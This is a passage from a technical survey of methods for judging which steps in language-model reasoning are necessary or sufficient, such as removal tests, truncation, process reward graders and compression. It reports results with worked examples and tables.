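| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
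| HARP | Outside model | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Activations | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Outside model | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

In absolute terms, Olmo's rationales for MATH-500 averaged 170 steps. The prefix was about 63 of these and the core about 11.

### Why random order does so well

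Activations gave the smallest core in nine of the ten comparisons, but it was only about 2 to 4 percentage points smaller than the core from random order. The exception was Olmo on HARP, where the core was 24.1% with random order and 26.3% with activations. Random order also gave a smaller core than Gemini's ranking in every comparison, by 5 to 12 points.

This suggests that many rationales contain several different cores. If a rationale had only one core, and adding steps to a sufficient subset never made it insufficient, the search could delete only the steps outside that core, and every order of deletion would end with the same steps. But the average size depends a good deal on the order. The garden example shows how this can happen if the search skips the prefix cut. Deleting step 2 early forces the search to keep steps 8 and 9, while deleting step 8 early forces it to keep steps 2 and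 6. The argument isn't conclusive, because extra steps can sometimes mislead a model and the sufficiency test is noisy.

The order of deletion can also affect the size of the core. Chowdhury and Manocha prove that greedy deletion always ends with a minimal sufficient subset, but it may not be the smallest one. This might help explain Gemini's poor results. A line that summarizes several earlier ones looks like a restatement, so a reader would probably delete it first. The search would then have to keep all of those earlier lines.

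A search that tries deletions in random order still checks each one, so its success doesn't show that a random selection of steps is enough. Chowdhury and Manocha deleted steps at random without this check, from rationales of about ten steps. With half the steps gone, models kept their original answer 47% of the time, compared with 79% for greedy deletion.

Their full greedy search reduced the average rationale from 9.9 steps to 5.3, and the model kept its answer in 86% of cases. Since the procedure accepts only deletions that preserve the answer, one would expect 100%, so perhaps the model's answers vary between runs. Random variation is certainly a concern with Nikankin and colleagues' test, which uses five completions. A subset that leads to the correct answer only half the time would still pass about 19% of the time, and the search tries failed deletions more than once, so some of the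 cores are probably too small.

### Predicting which steps are removable

Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether removable steps can be identified from a model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. They labelled steps in the core "non-removable" and steps that the search dropped at the outset for low influence "removable", and left out the rest. They trained a probe, here a small neural network, to predict the label from the activations at each step. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

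The probes were at least 80% accurate for every model and dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the same kind of steps from the text with at most about 60% accuracy, even when it could read the rest of the rationale. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, since they were trained on labelled examples and Gemini was given none. Text classifiers trained on such examples did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

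A step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they contain information about whether the step will be removable before the model writes the later steps that might use it. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the probe's input came from the step without the preceding text, so most of this information depends on that text. Probes that used one model's activations could also predict which steps were removable from another model's rationales about as well as from its own.

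The probe results could be circular, because the labels came from a ranking based on the model's internals. To check, Nikankin and colleagues trained new probes on labels from the random-order search, and these were still 75% to 83% accurate. This also limits what one can conclude from the success of random order. If chance alone determined which steps survived, no probe could predict them, so some steps must be much harder to replace than others, even if the core isn't unique.

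### Cutting off the end

A simpler test keeps the steps in order and removes them only from the end. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to find out whether a model's answer was already fixed before its reasoning ended. They cut each rationale off after every sentence, included an empty version, and had a 175-billion-parameter model answer from what was left. Having the complete rationale instead of none changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model was 96% accurate with or without a rationale.

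Zhai and colleagues turned truncation into a score for long rationales. They take a rationale of N steps that ends in the correct answer, and find the smallest number of opening steps, k*, after which the model gives the correct answer if it has to stop thinking and respond. The redundancy ratio is

ρ = 1 − k*/N

In the garden example the scorer first has both areas after step 6, so ρ = 1 − 6/10 = 40%.

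They applied this to 1,880 correct rationales from four models, and repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini answering from the shortened text instead of the original model:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, GPT-4o-mini answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

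Redundancy was lower on harder problems but remained substantial. From the easiest to the hardest level of MATH-500, it fell from 73% to 46% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 95% to 85% for QwQ-32B.

In six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, the median k* was 1, meaning that the first step was enough for at least half of the correct rationales. Zhai and colleagues never tested the question with no steps, so this result doesn't show whether the model needed even the first step. If a model can answer from the question alone, k* will usually be 1 and the ratio will be 1 − 1/N, which depends only on the number of steps the model wrote. A 5-step rationale would then be 80% redundant and a 50-step one 98% redundant, even though the model needed no steps from either.

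*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a very different result for two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B. The first step alone gave the right answer in under 5% of the GSM8K problems that they eventually solved. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) address the problem more directly by excluding questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning. They look for the sentence that most increases the model's confidence, after which the answer is usually settled. This sentence came 43% to 68% of the way through the rationale for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through for a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

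So a long redundant ending is common even on questions that require reasoning, but its length varies greatly by model. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also reports that five models generated 41% to 52% of their tokens after they could already give their final answers. Similarly, in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), cutting 67.4% of the reasoning tokens lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

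Errors in the text after that point can still change the answer. Scalena and colleagues changed half the numbers in the later part of gpt-oss-20b's rationales and left the earlier part intact. The model kept its answer in 72% of cases. In the other 28%, the corrupted ending changed the answer, even though the earlier part alone had been enough to reach it.

It is also much easier to find k* afterwards, when the correct answer is known, than while the model is writing. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps had the same final number. This cut the number of words by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats intermediate results before its last calculation. Scalena and colleagues instead used probes on the model's activations, which shortened the rationale by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

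Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that excessive length is unavoidable when training rewards only correct answers, but their conclusion holds only if the language model can't detect when it has succeeded. In their mathematical model, a problem requires K successful moves, each attempted move succeeds with probability p, and no policy with a finite expected length can be optimal. However, a policy that stops once it has K successes is always right and needs only K/p attempts on average, which is six when K = 3 and p = 0.5. Real models may often be unable to detect success, in which case further checking would be useful.

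### When the two methods disagree

Truncation and subset search can give very different results for the same rationale. For the garden problem:

| Method | Steps kept | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut off the end | 1 to 6 | 40% |
| Cut off the end, then delete within the prefix | 2 and 6 | 80% |
| Delete anywhere, with shortcut steps allowed | 7 or 10 | 90% |

Truncation keeps the false start in step 3 and the correction in step 4 because they come before something the scorer needs. The subset search removes them.

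The same difference appears in real results. Zhai and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues both tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500. Zhai and colleagues found a redundancy ratio of 61%, so truncation leaves about 39% of the steps. In Nikankin and colleagues' subset search, the prefix was 54% of the rationale and the core was 23% of the prefix, or about 12% of the whole rationale. The comparison is rough because the two groups divided the text into steps differently and only Nikankin and colleagues excluded problems the model could solve without reasoning. That exclusion, along with the removal of shortcut steps, probably explains why their prefixes were longer.

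A low redundancy ratio is weak evidence that a rationale is efficient. Zhai and colleagues describe a 45-step solution to a base-conversion problem in which the model needed all 45 steps before it could answer, so the ratio was zero. They call this reasoning efficient because each step makes a new substitution. They may be right, but the ratio would also be zero if 44 useless steps came before one decisive step.

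Truncation is the more relevant test for saving computation. A model can stop before writing a redundant ending, but a core of scattered steps can be identified only after the model has written everything around them.

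## Can needed steps be recognised from the text alone?

Removal tests take a lot of computation because a model has to answer again for every step or set of steps deleted. Reading the rationale takes much less work. In the garden rationale, a reader can see that step 4 corrects step 3, and that steps 8 to 10 check a result the model already had. Several methods automate this kind of reading, and others use human readers. These methods don't test whether the answer changes, so they rely on visible signs that a step is useful or useless.

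### Detecting repetition

One such sign is that a step repeats an earlier one. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for written reasoning, compare steps by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean much the same. One of the scores is

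Repetition-Step = (1 − highest similarity between any step and an earlier one) / 2

Suppose steps 7 and 10 of the garden rationale, which both arrive at 228, are the most similar pair, with a similarity of 0.8. The score is 0.1, which is poor, since higher is better. Because only the most similar pair counts, a rationale with one repeated step can score as badly as one that repeats every step. Longer rationales also have more chances to contain a close match, since 10 steps make 45 pairs and 50 steps make 1,225.

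ROSCOE separately scores redundancy, meaning information that may be new and true but isn't needed for the answer. It compares each step with a reference solution and penalises the rationale for the step that least resembles anything in that solution. If the reference solution to the garden problem subtracts the lawn from the garden, a rationale that correctly adds up the strips of path could look redundant throughout.

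When Golovneva and colleagues duplicated steps in a set of commonsense explanations, the repetition scores separated every altered explanation from the unaltered ones. Agreement with expert judgements of real model output was weaker. The correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 across five datasets for the group of scores that includes Repetition-Step, and these are the best results for any type of error, not for repetition specifically. A cut-off that worked on one dataset could also mark almost every rationale in another as faulty.

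### Why a grader of correctness may approve a useless step

A process reward model grades each step of a solution, usually so that training can reward good steps as well as right answers. If its training labels are only "correct" and "incorrect", a true but useless step counts as correct. In the garden problem, "918 is an even number" would get the same label as "the lawn is 690 square metres".

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, address this with a grader called ReasonEval, which has three labels. A positive step is correct and helps to solve the problem, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong. They trained it on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps that GPT-4 wrote. From the probabilities of the three labels they calculate:

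validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)

redundancy = P(neutral)

If the remark about even numbers gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, its validity is 0.95 and its redundancy is 0.90. A whole solution is scored by the lowest validity and the highest redundancy among its steps.

Seven versions of ReasonEval, built on different language models, were much better at finding errors than redundancy. Given one faulty and one sound step, they ranked the pair correctly 80% to 93% of the time when the fault was an error, but only 67% to 72% when it was redundancy. Guessing would give 50%. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with only two labels, scored 77% on errors and 53% on redundancy. ReasonEval had an advantage on the redundancy examples, which came from the test portion of PRM800K, because it was trained on the same kind of labels. A larger model didn't help with redundancy, as the 34-billion-parameter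 version was the worst of the seven at finding redundant steps, despite being the best at finding errors.

In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after using GPT-4o to insert flaws into correct solutions. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, 14 open process reward models averaged 60.0 for flaws such as false statements and contradictions, but 51.7 for redundant and circular steps. People scored 81.0 on the latter. Part of the problem is that some models approve most steps, even flawed ones. The 7-billion-parameter ReasonEval correctly judged 95.5% of the sound steps but only 21.2% of the flawed ones.

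### Inserting useless steps on purpose

Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, tested graders on steps that they had designed to be true but useless. Their benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, contains 7,473 solutions to grade-school problems and 20,181 inserted steps. Each solution has one of five kinds of inefficiency. For the step "Adults = 10 * 8 = 80", which works out what ten adults paid for tickets, these are:

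- Duplication: the same line again.
- Paraphrase: "10 multiplied by 8 equals 80".
- Decomposition: separate steps to identify the 10, identify the 8, multiply them and state the result.
- Circular reasoning: dividing 80 by 10 to get 8, then multiplying back to get 80.
- Irrelevance: true remarks that don't help, such as one about the adults buying tickets instead of snacks.

A simple rule produced the duplicates, and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Lee and Yu manually checked 120 examples, 30 of each kind that GPT-4o wrote. All 30 circular examples and 29 of the 30 irrelevant ones were valid. Four decompositions failed, mainly because the original step was too simple to split. Lee and Yu checked whether the new text preserved the solution's logic and added no progress, but not whether a model answers equally well without it.

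The table shows the percentage of inserted steps that each evaluator kept, where lower is better. The last column gives the range for original steps across the five sets.

| Evaluator | Duplication | Paraphrase | Decomposition | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasonEval 7B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 79.2 | 48.1 | 15.1 | 95.7–99.0 |
| ReasonEval 34B | 77.8 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 37.6 | 3.3 | 91.2–95.7 |
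| ThinkPRM 1.5B | 62.6 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 66.7 | 73.4–78.1 |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 68.5 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 76.2 | 80.0 | 80.0–88.8 |
| ThinkPRM 14B | 85.8 | 88.6 | 81.5 | 91.2 | 84.7 | 87.1–92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 96.8 | 95.1 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 97.5 | 94.3–96.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 83.7 | 89.0 | 91.1 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 94.6–95.5 |
| CAID (Lee and Yu's measure) | 0.0 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 1.9 | 16.0 | 48.0–57.5 |

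The ThinkPRM and Qwen graders kept inserted steps nearly as often as original ones, as one would expect of models trained to judge correctness. The 34-billion-parameter version of ReasonEval rejected about 97% of the irrelevant steps while keeping 91% of the original ones, though it was worse at rejecting repeated steps. Lee and Yu's conclusion that existing evaluators are essentially blind to inefficiency is therefore too strong for ReasonEval.

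The decomposition results are harder to interpret because the small steps replace the original calculation instead of following it. An evaluator that rejected every small step would get a perfect score, but deleting all of those steps would also delete the calculation.

### Four signals of a useless step

CAID, or Context-Aware Information Density, needs no training on labelled steps. It uses two small language models to calculate four signals:

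| Signal | Calculation | What happens to the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the previous step | Cosine similarity of the two steps | Deleted if above 0.85 |
| Relevance | Cosine similarity of the step and the question | Deleted if below 0.25 |
| Information density | Logarithm of the step's perplexity, divided by its length | Merged if below 0.1 |
| Change in context | 1 − similarity of the text before and after adding the step | Merged if below 0.03, a limit that shrinks by 5% per step |

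To merge a step, a language model rewrites it more briefly as part of the text before it.

An exact copy next to its original has a similarity of 1, so CAID is bound to catch it. The paraphrases and circular steps are a better test, and CAID caught about 98% of both. But it also flagged around half of the original steps. Lee and Yu argue that the flagged steps really are inefficient, since CAID marked 98.5% of them for merging and only 1.5% for deletion. One example is "Each child's ticket is $4", which comes right after a line that calculates the $4. That sentence could be shorter, but it also identifies the $4 as the price of a child's ticket.

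A more basic problem is that the density signal penalises long steps even when every word is informative. It divides the logarithm of perplexity by the step's length, but that logarithm is already an average per token. With natural logarithms, a 20-token step with a perplexity of 20 has a density of 3.0/20 = 0.15 and passes. A 40-token step with the same perplexity has a density of 0.075, so CAID marks it for merging.

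### Testing the signals by compression

Lee and Yu tested whether the flagged text mattered with a procedure they call PACE. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write rationales, compressed them according to CAID, removed the final-answer line and asked the model to answer from what was left. PACE saved 31.0% of tokens on GSM8K, 52.9% on StrategyQA (commonsense questions) and 43.6% on ARC-Challenge (science questions). Accuracy fell slightly on the first two and rose slightly on ARC-Challenge, by less than one percentage point each time.

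On GSM8K, they also compared PACE with several alternatives:

| Treatment | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 82.0% |
| PACE | 31.0% | 81.1% |
| Delete the last step only | 0.3% | 80.1% |
| Delete 30% of steps at random | 21.4% | 76.9% |
| Delete 50% of steps at random | 32.9% | 66.7% |
| Delete the last step and others at random, 50% in all | 29.4% | 62.6% |
| Delete steps flagged for similarity, relevance or density | 20.1% | 84.5% |
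| PACE with ThinkPRM-14B choosing the steps | 7.2% | 79.8% |
| PACE with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B choosing the steps | 5.9% | 83.0% |

Lee and Yu emphasise that PACE was 14 points more accurate than random deletion at a similar saving. But that comparison favours PACE, because it rewrites many of the steps it flags, while random deletion removes every step it selects. A fairer control would merge steps chosen at random.

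The results for deletion alone are more convincing. Deleting the steps flagged for similarity, relevance or density saved about as many tokens as deleting 30% at random, but accuracy was nearly 8 points higher, so these signals find text that the model doesn't need. This wasn't true of the steps that barely changed the context, since accuracy fell to 76.7% when Lee and Yu deleted those as well.

The remove-last control tests whether the model copies its answer from the final step. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, so copying from that step can't explain most of the correct answers. However, an earlier step may also state the answer. There is also no baseline without a rationale, so some questions may have been easy enough to answer regardless of changes to the text.

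### Is similarity a good guide?

On GSM8K, deleting steps solely because they were highly similar to the previous step saved 7.4% of tokens, and accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.5%. CAID flags only the later copy of a repeated step, whereas deleting one step at a time makes both copies look redundant.

But a step can closely resemble the one before it and still be essential. Suppose a rationale for the garden problem contains "the lawn is 25 by 32" followed by "no, the lawn is 23 by 30". The wording is almost the same, but deleting the correction would leave only the mistake. Comparing neighbouring steps also misses repetition after a gap, such as step 10 of the garden rationale, which repeats the result 228.

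Low similarity to the question is a weaker sign that a step is unnecessary. The step "918 − 690 = 228" has little in common with a question about a garden path, but it produces the answer. Restating the question would score very well for relevance, yet ReasonEval treats such restatements as redundant. On GSM8K, the relevance rule raised the share of tokens saved by deletion only slightly, from 7.4% to 8.9%. Longer mathematical solutions would be a harder test, because their later steps often involve quantities that are not in the question.

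### What people call essential

People can recognise a correction or an intermediate result that a similarity score would miss. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) recruited 21 graduate students to label the reasoning of six models on 100 programming tasks. The 600 rationales contained 3,772 steps. A step was essential if it introduced necessary information, did a required calculation or made a crucial connection, and non-essential if it was redundant or elaborated without advancing the solution. The efficiency score is the proportion of steps labelled essential.

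In one example, a model works out the requirements, chooses an approach, gives the implementation details and then adds a checklist to verify the result. Only the checklist is non-essential, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

Efficiency problems appeared in 33.5% of the 600 cases, but most rationales had few non-essential steps. Five of the models averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, with OpenAI's o3-mini the highest. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.80, and its scores varied much more. In mathematics, by contrast, Zhai and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of single deletions changed the answer. The two studies used different tasks, and Xue and colleagues had asked the models to organise their reasoning into numbered steps, which averaged only six per task. The measures differ too, because an annotator judges whether a step contributes to the solution as written, even if a model could have worked out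 the same thing without it.

Three people labelled each task, and their agreement on efficiency was 0.926, where 1 is perfect. This is the reliability of the three annotators' average, and it implies about 0.81 for a single annotator. It measures agreement on the score for a whole rationale, so two people who each call one step in four non-essential give it the same score, 0.75, even if they choose different steps.

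Xue and colleagues asked the models to solve tasks again in fewer steps, rather than deleting the non-essential steps. The models often still succeeded on ordinary tasks with 10% to 30% fewer steps, but most failed on hard tasks with 10% fewer. The hard-task results rest on only two to five solved tasks per model, and a model that has to write fewer steps may drop essential ones.

### Is a correct double-check redundant?

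The checklist example depends on a rule about verification, and so do many other labels. Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) state their rule in *ATTNPO*, where they had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label steps as necessary, redundant or uncertain. According to the instructions, checking reasoning that is already correct is usually redundant, and so is solving the problem again by another method. A check is necessary if it finds and corrects an error or adds essential justification.

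By this rule, steps 8 to 10 of the garden rationale are redundant. If the other seven steps are essential, the efficiency score is 0.7. An annotator who values independent confirmation could call all ten steps essential, making the score 1.0. The check could also earn credit under Zhao and colleagues' test, which uses damaged earlier steps.

Some checks are also more informative than others. Lee and Yu's circular steps only reverse a calculation, so they can't reveal that it was the wrong calculation. Suppose a model takes the lawn to be 25 by 32, or 800 square metres, and gets 918 − 800 = 118 for the path. Adding 118 to 800 gives 918, which doesn't reveal the mistake, but adding up the areas of the strips of path would. A rule that treats both kinds of check as redundant ignores this difference.

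Labelling a check as needed or redundant by whether it found an error also requires hindsight, because the result isn't available until the check is done. Suppose a model makes a slip in 10% of its solutions and always catches it by checking. Annotators would label 90% of its checks redundant, but if it stopped checking, its accuracy could fall by 10 percentage points.

Nie and colleagues used only problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight, because on harder ones exploration can look redundant and still contribute to the solution. Even on these easier problems, agreement among the three annotators was moderate, at 0.59 and 0.64 for the rationales of two models (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nie and colleagues kept only the steps on which all three agreed, which makes the labels more consistent but leaves out the disputed cases. Labels that all three agree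 on may still not match the results of a removal test. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiments, one of these annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at most about 60% accurate against such a test.

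## Can a rationale score well on both criteria?

A rationale can score well on both necessity and whole-rationale sufficiency, because a complete rationale can lead to the answer even if every step is needed. It is harder to score well on both necessity and subset sufficiency. If a few steps are enough on their own, the scorer can usually still reach the answer when any one of the other steps is removed.

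### A small sufficient subset limits necessity

Suppose a rationale has ten steps, three of which are enough for the scorer to reach the answer, and that adding steps never undoes this support. Removing any one of the other seven steps leaves those three in place, so the scorer still reaches the answer. None of the seven is therefore necessary, and at most three of the ten steps (30%) can be. In general, if k out of n steps suffice, at most k/n of the steps are necessary.

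The true share is often lower, because a necessary step must belong to every sufficient subset. If two sufficient subsets have no step in common, no step is necessary. In the garden rationale, steps 2 and 6 are enough to find the area of the path, and so are steps 8 and 9. Deleting any single step leaves at least one of these pairs intact.

A rationale therefore meets both criteria in full only if it is itself a minimal sufficient subset.

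A similar limit applies to probabilities. A step's contribution is the amount by which the log-probability of the answer (the natural logarithm of its probability) falls when that step is removed. Suppose that adding a step never lowers the probability of the answer, and that this probability is 0.90 with the full rationale and 0.88 with only three of its steps. Deleting any one of the other steps must then leave the probability between 0.88 and 0.90, so that step contributes at most ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02, to the log-probability.

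The case of two separate subsets also undermines an argument by Basu and Chakraborty. They imagine a model with k separate lines of reasoning, each enough for the answer. Deleting a step disrupts at most one line, so they infer that at most 1/k of the steps can be necessary. GPT-5.4's necessity was 0.1% on the sentiment of film reviews, which they take to imply at least 1,000 lines of reasoning behind a choice between "positive" and "negative". They consider that absurd, so they reject redundancy as an explanation.

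But their inequality gives a maximum for k, not a minimum. Two separate lines of reasoning are already enough to reduce necessity to zero. In this case there were probably more than two, since 98.2% of GPT-5.4's sentences gave the answer when the model saw only that sentence and the review. (The review alone may also have been enough.)

### When extra steps undo the support

Adding steps can undo the support if one of them is misleading. Here is a different rationale for the garden problem:

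1. The garden is 918 square metres.
2. The lawn is 690 square metres.
3. But the path takes 2 metres off only one end of each side, so the lawn must be 800 square metres.
4. That objection is wrong, because the path takes 2 metres off both ends, so the first figure for the lawn stands.

A scorer that can subtract but not multiply might respond as follows:

| Steps shown | Scorer's answer |
| --- | --- |
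| 1 and 2 | 228 (correct) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 118 (wrong) |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 228 (correct) |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 228 (correct) |

The rebuttal in step 4 is necessary because without it the scorer accepts the objection in step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are also necessary because each supplies a number that appears nowhere else. Yet steps 1 and 2 are sufficient without the objection or the rebuttal. So three of the four steps are necessary (75%), although the bound would allow only two (50%).

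Real rationales also break the assumption that extra steps never reduce support. Wang and colleagues found that an average of 42.85% of the steps in correct rationales had negative contributions, meaning that the scorer became more confident without them. Most contributions were close to zero, though, so many of these steps probably did little harm.

MiniMax-M2.5's nine steps on the review "very, very slow" are a clearer exception. Six of the steps were each enough on their own for the model to give the right answer, so by the argument above, no step should have been necessary. Yet deleting any one of four steps changed the answer. Either some of the steps were misleading in combination, or the model's answer was sensitive to small changes in the text.

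Still, results for whole models mostly follow the pattern the bound predicts. On grade-school mathematics, Basu and Chakraborty measured 87.5% necessity and 1.7% single-step sufficiency for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 3.6% and 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### When the decisive step appears twice

Repetition causes a different problem for methods that look for a sufficient subset by ranking steps. Suppose that a news item claims a city has banned bicycles, and a model writes six steps to show that the story is fake. With all six, the scorer gives "fake" a probability of 0.95. Here are invented figures for deleting each step:

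| Step | Probability without it | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The city's register of bylaws contains no such ban. | 0.948 | 0.002 |
| 2. The article names no source. | 0.940 | 0.011 |
| 3. The headline is sensational. | 0.945 | 0.005 |
| 4. The website has published invented stories before. | 0.930 | 0.021 |
| 5. The article gives no date for the ban. | 0.950 | 0.000 |
| 6. As a final check, the register lists no such ban. | 0.948 | 0.002 |

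The register is the decisive evidence, but steps 1 and 6 both mention it, so deleting one step leaves the evidence available in the other. Suppose that deleting both steps lowers the probability to 0.60. Their joint contribution is then 0.46, more than 200 times the contribution measured for either step alone.

Wang and colleagues would keep steps 4, 2 and 3. Even if those three give a probability of only 0.60, the rationale may have a small sufficient subset, because steps 1, 2 and 4 might give 0.945, almost as much as the full text.

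Although harmless, the duplicate also greatly lowers necessity if one measures it by the average contribution of the steps, which is 0.007 here. If we delete step 6 and the other contributions stay the same, step 1 gets the credit for the register and the average rises to about 0.10, roughly 14 times higher.

This may be one reason why Wang and colleagues found so few small sufficient subsets. Only 2.8% of correct rationales passed their test with the top two steps, and 12.9% with four or fewer. The test is also strict, because the selected steps have to make the answer slightly more probable than the full rationale does. It requires the log-probability from the selected steps to be at least 0.99 times that from the full rationale, and log-probabilities are negative. If the full rationale gives the answer a probability of 0.900, the selected steps have to give it about 0.901, so even the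 full rationale would fail the test.

One solution is to delete steps one after another, as Nikankin and colleagues do, so that once one copy is gone, the other has to be kept. Another is to delete related steps together. Wang and colleagues do this in a second score. They group similar steps into "perspectives", such as checking the source, and measure the effect of removing a whole perspective. Steps 1 and 6 would probably fall into the same perspective, so removing it could show how much the register matters.

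### Four ways to combine the criteria

Methods that use both criteria, such as LonsRex, which Wang and colleagues use to select training data, differ in what has to be sufficient and in whether sufficiency is good:

| Method | What has to suffice | Effect of high sufficiency | Combination with necessity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERASER (DeYoung and colleagues) | The whole excerpt | Reward | Two separate scores |
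| PNS (Yu and colleagues) | The whole rationale | Precondition | Pruning of unnecessary steps, if the whole suffices |
| LonsRex (Wang and colleagues) | The three steps with the largest contributions | Penalty | Necessity × (1 − sufficiency) |
| Step-level product (Basu and Chakraborty) | Each step alone | Penalty | Necessity × (1 − sufficiency) |

The first two methods avoid the basic conflict. ERASER tests the excerpt as a whole, so an excerpt that contains both mentions of the register could score well on both measures. DeYoung and colleagues chose not to favour either score because the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use, and they call their leaderboard a "results board". Yu and colleagues' two criteria share a goal, which is a chain that gives the correct answer and contains nothing that could be removed.

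The sufficiency penalty in the two products covers something that necessity already measures. Suppose one step of a ten-step rationale suffices alone, and extra steps never undo support. Only that step can then be necessary, so Basu and Chakraborty's product is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Without the penalty the maximum would be 0.1, so the penalty makes little difference. If two steps each suffice alone, necessity is zero, and the product is zero with or without the penalty.

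In LonsRex, the penalty has more effect. Sufficiency there is the log-probability from the top three steps minus that from the full rationale. This difference is usually negative, so the multiplier is usually above 1. The multiplier is 1 if the three steps give the same probability as the full rationale, and 1.69 if they give half that probability. This favours long derivations that need all of their steps, but also rationales whose best steps the ranking has missed. In the bicycle example, the multiplier is 1.46, but it would be about 1.01 with the better choice of three steps.

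### Trading support against length

Another approach is to accept that support and brevity compete and to set a price for length. In a simple version, a rationale's score is the probability of the answer minus a fixed price per step. With invented probabilities for three rationales:

| Rationale | Probability of the answer | Score at 0.001 per step | Score at 0.01 per step | Score at 0.2 per step |
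| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps | 0.95 | **0.940** | 0.85 | −1.05 |
| Three steps | 0.93 | 0.927 | **0.90** | 0.33 |
| One step | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.59 | **0.40** |

The method finds the best rationale for a given length penalty, but someone still has to decide how much support to give up for a shorter text.

The information bottleneck is a more general form of this idea. It looks for a compressed version of an input that retains as much information as possible about the answer and as little as possible about everything else. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, applied it to excerpts. One network gives each sentence a probability of being in the excerpt, and another predicts the label from the selected sentences. They trained both to minimise

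prediction error + β × Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

where pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j, π is the share of the text that the excerpt should contain, and β is the price. The KL divergence is zero when pⱼ equals π. If π is 0.2, selecting a sentence with probability 0.9 costs about 1.15 times β, so the network will do this only if the sentence improves the prediction enough.

Shorter excerpts made the predictions less accurate, but passages that people had marked did better than the full text. On a scale from 0 to 100 (F1, which combines precision and recall), the scores were:

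| Text used for the prediction | Film reviews | Fact verification | Yes/no questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 91.0 | 89.5 | 65.6 |
| Excerpt from the information bottleneck | 84.0 | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| Passages marked by people | 97.0 | 91.8 | 85.9 |

So a short text can support the answer better than a long one if it contains the right sentences. However, people chose these passages because they supported the correct label, so the selection reveals some of the answer. The 97.0 is better read as a ceiling than as a score a model could be expected to match.

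*Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) adapts the method to written reasoning. The model still sees the question when it answers, so the rationale only has to supply what the question doesn't make directly available. During training, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus β times the total surprisal of the rationale. A token's surprisal is the negative log of the probability that a separate language model gives it, given the rationale's earlier tokens but not the question.

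Massoli and colleagues used β = 0.00005 for mild compression and 0.00015 for stronger compression. A passage with a total surprisal of 1,000 therefore incurs a penalty of 0.05 or 0.15, so it is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 or 15 percentage points, respectively.

If every token had the same surprisal, this would be an ordinary length penalty. Massoli and colleagues object to length penalties because they penalize filler as much as essential reasoning. But a surprisal penalty should be smaller for a verbatim copy of an earlier sentence than for a new calculation of the same length, because a language model can easily predict the repetition. The penalty may also be larger for an unexpected but essential number than for a stock phrase.

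In tests on five sets of mathematics problems, mild compression with this method shortened the average rationale from DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by about 24% and raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. A rival method that trains the model to hit a target length lowered accuracy by 13.8 points on one of the sets, AIME 2024, though it also compressed the text heavily. These results don't show whether individual steps are necessary, because a useless step can survive compression if it is short and predictable enough.

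### How often the criteria disagree

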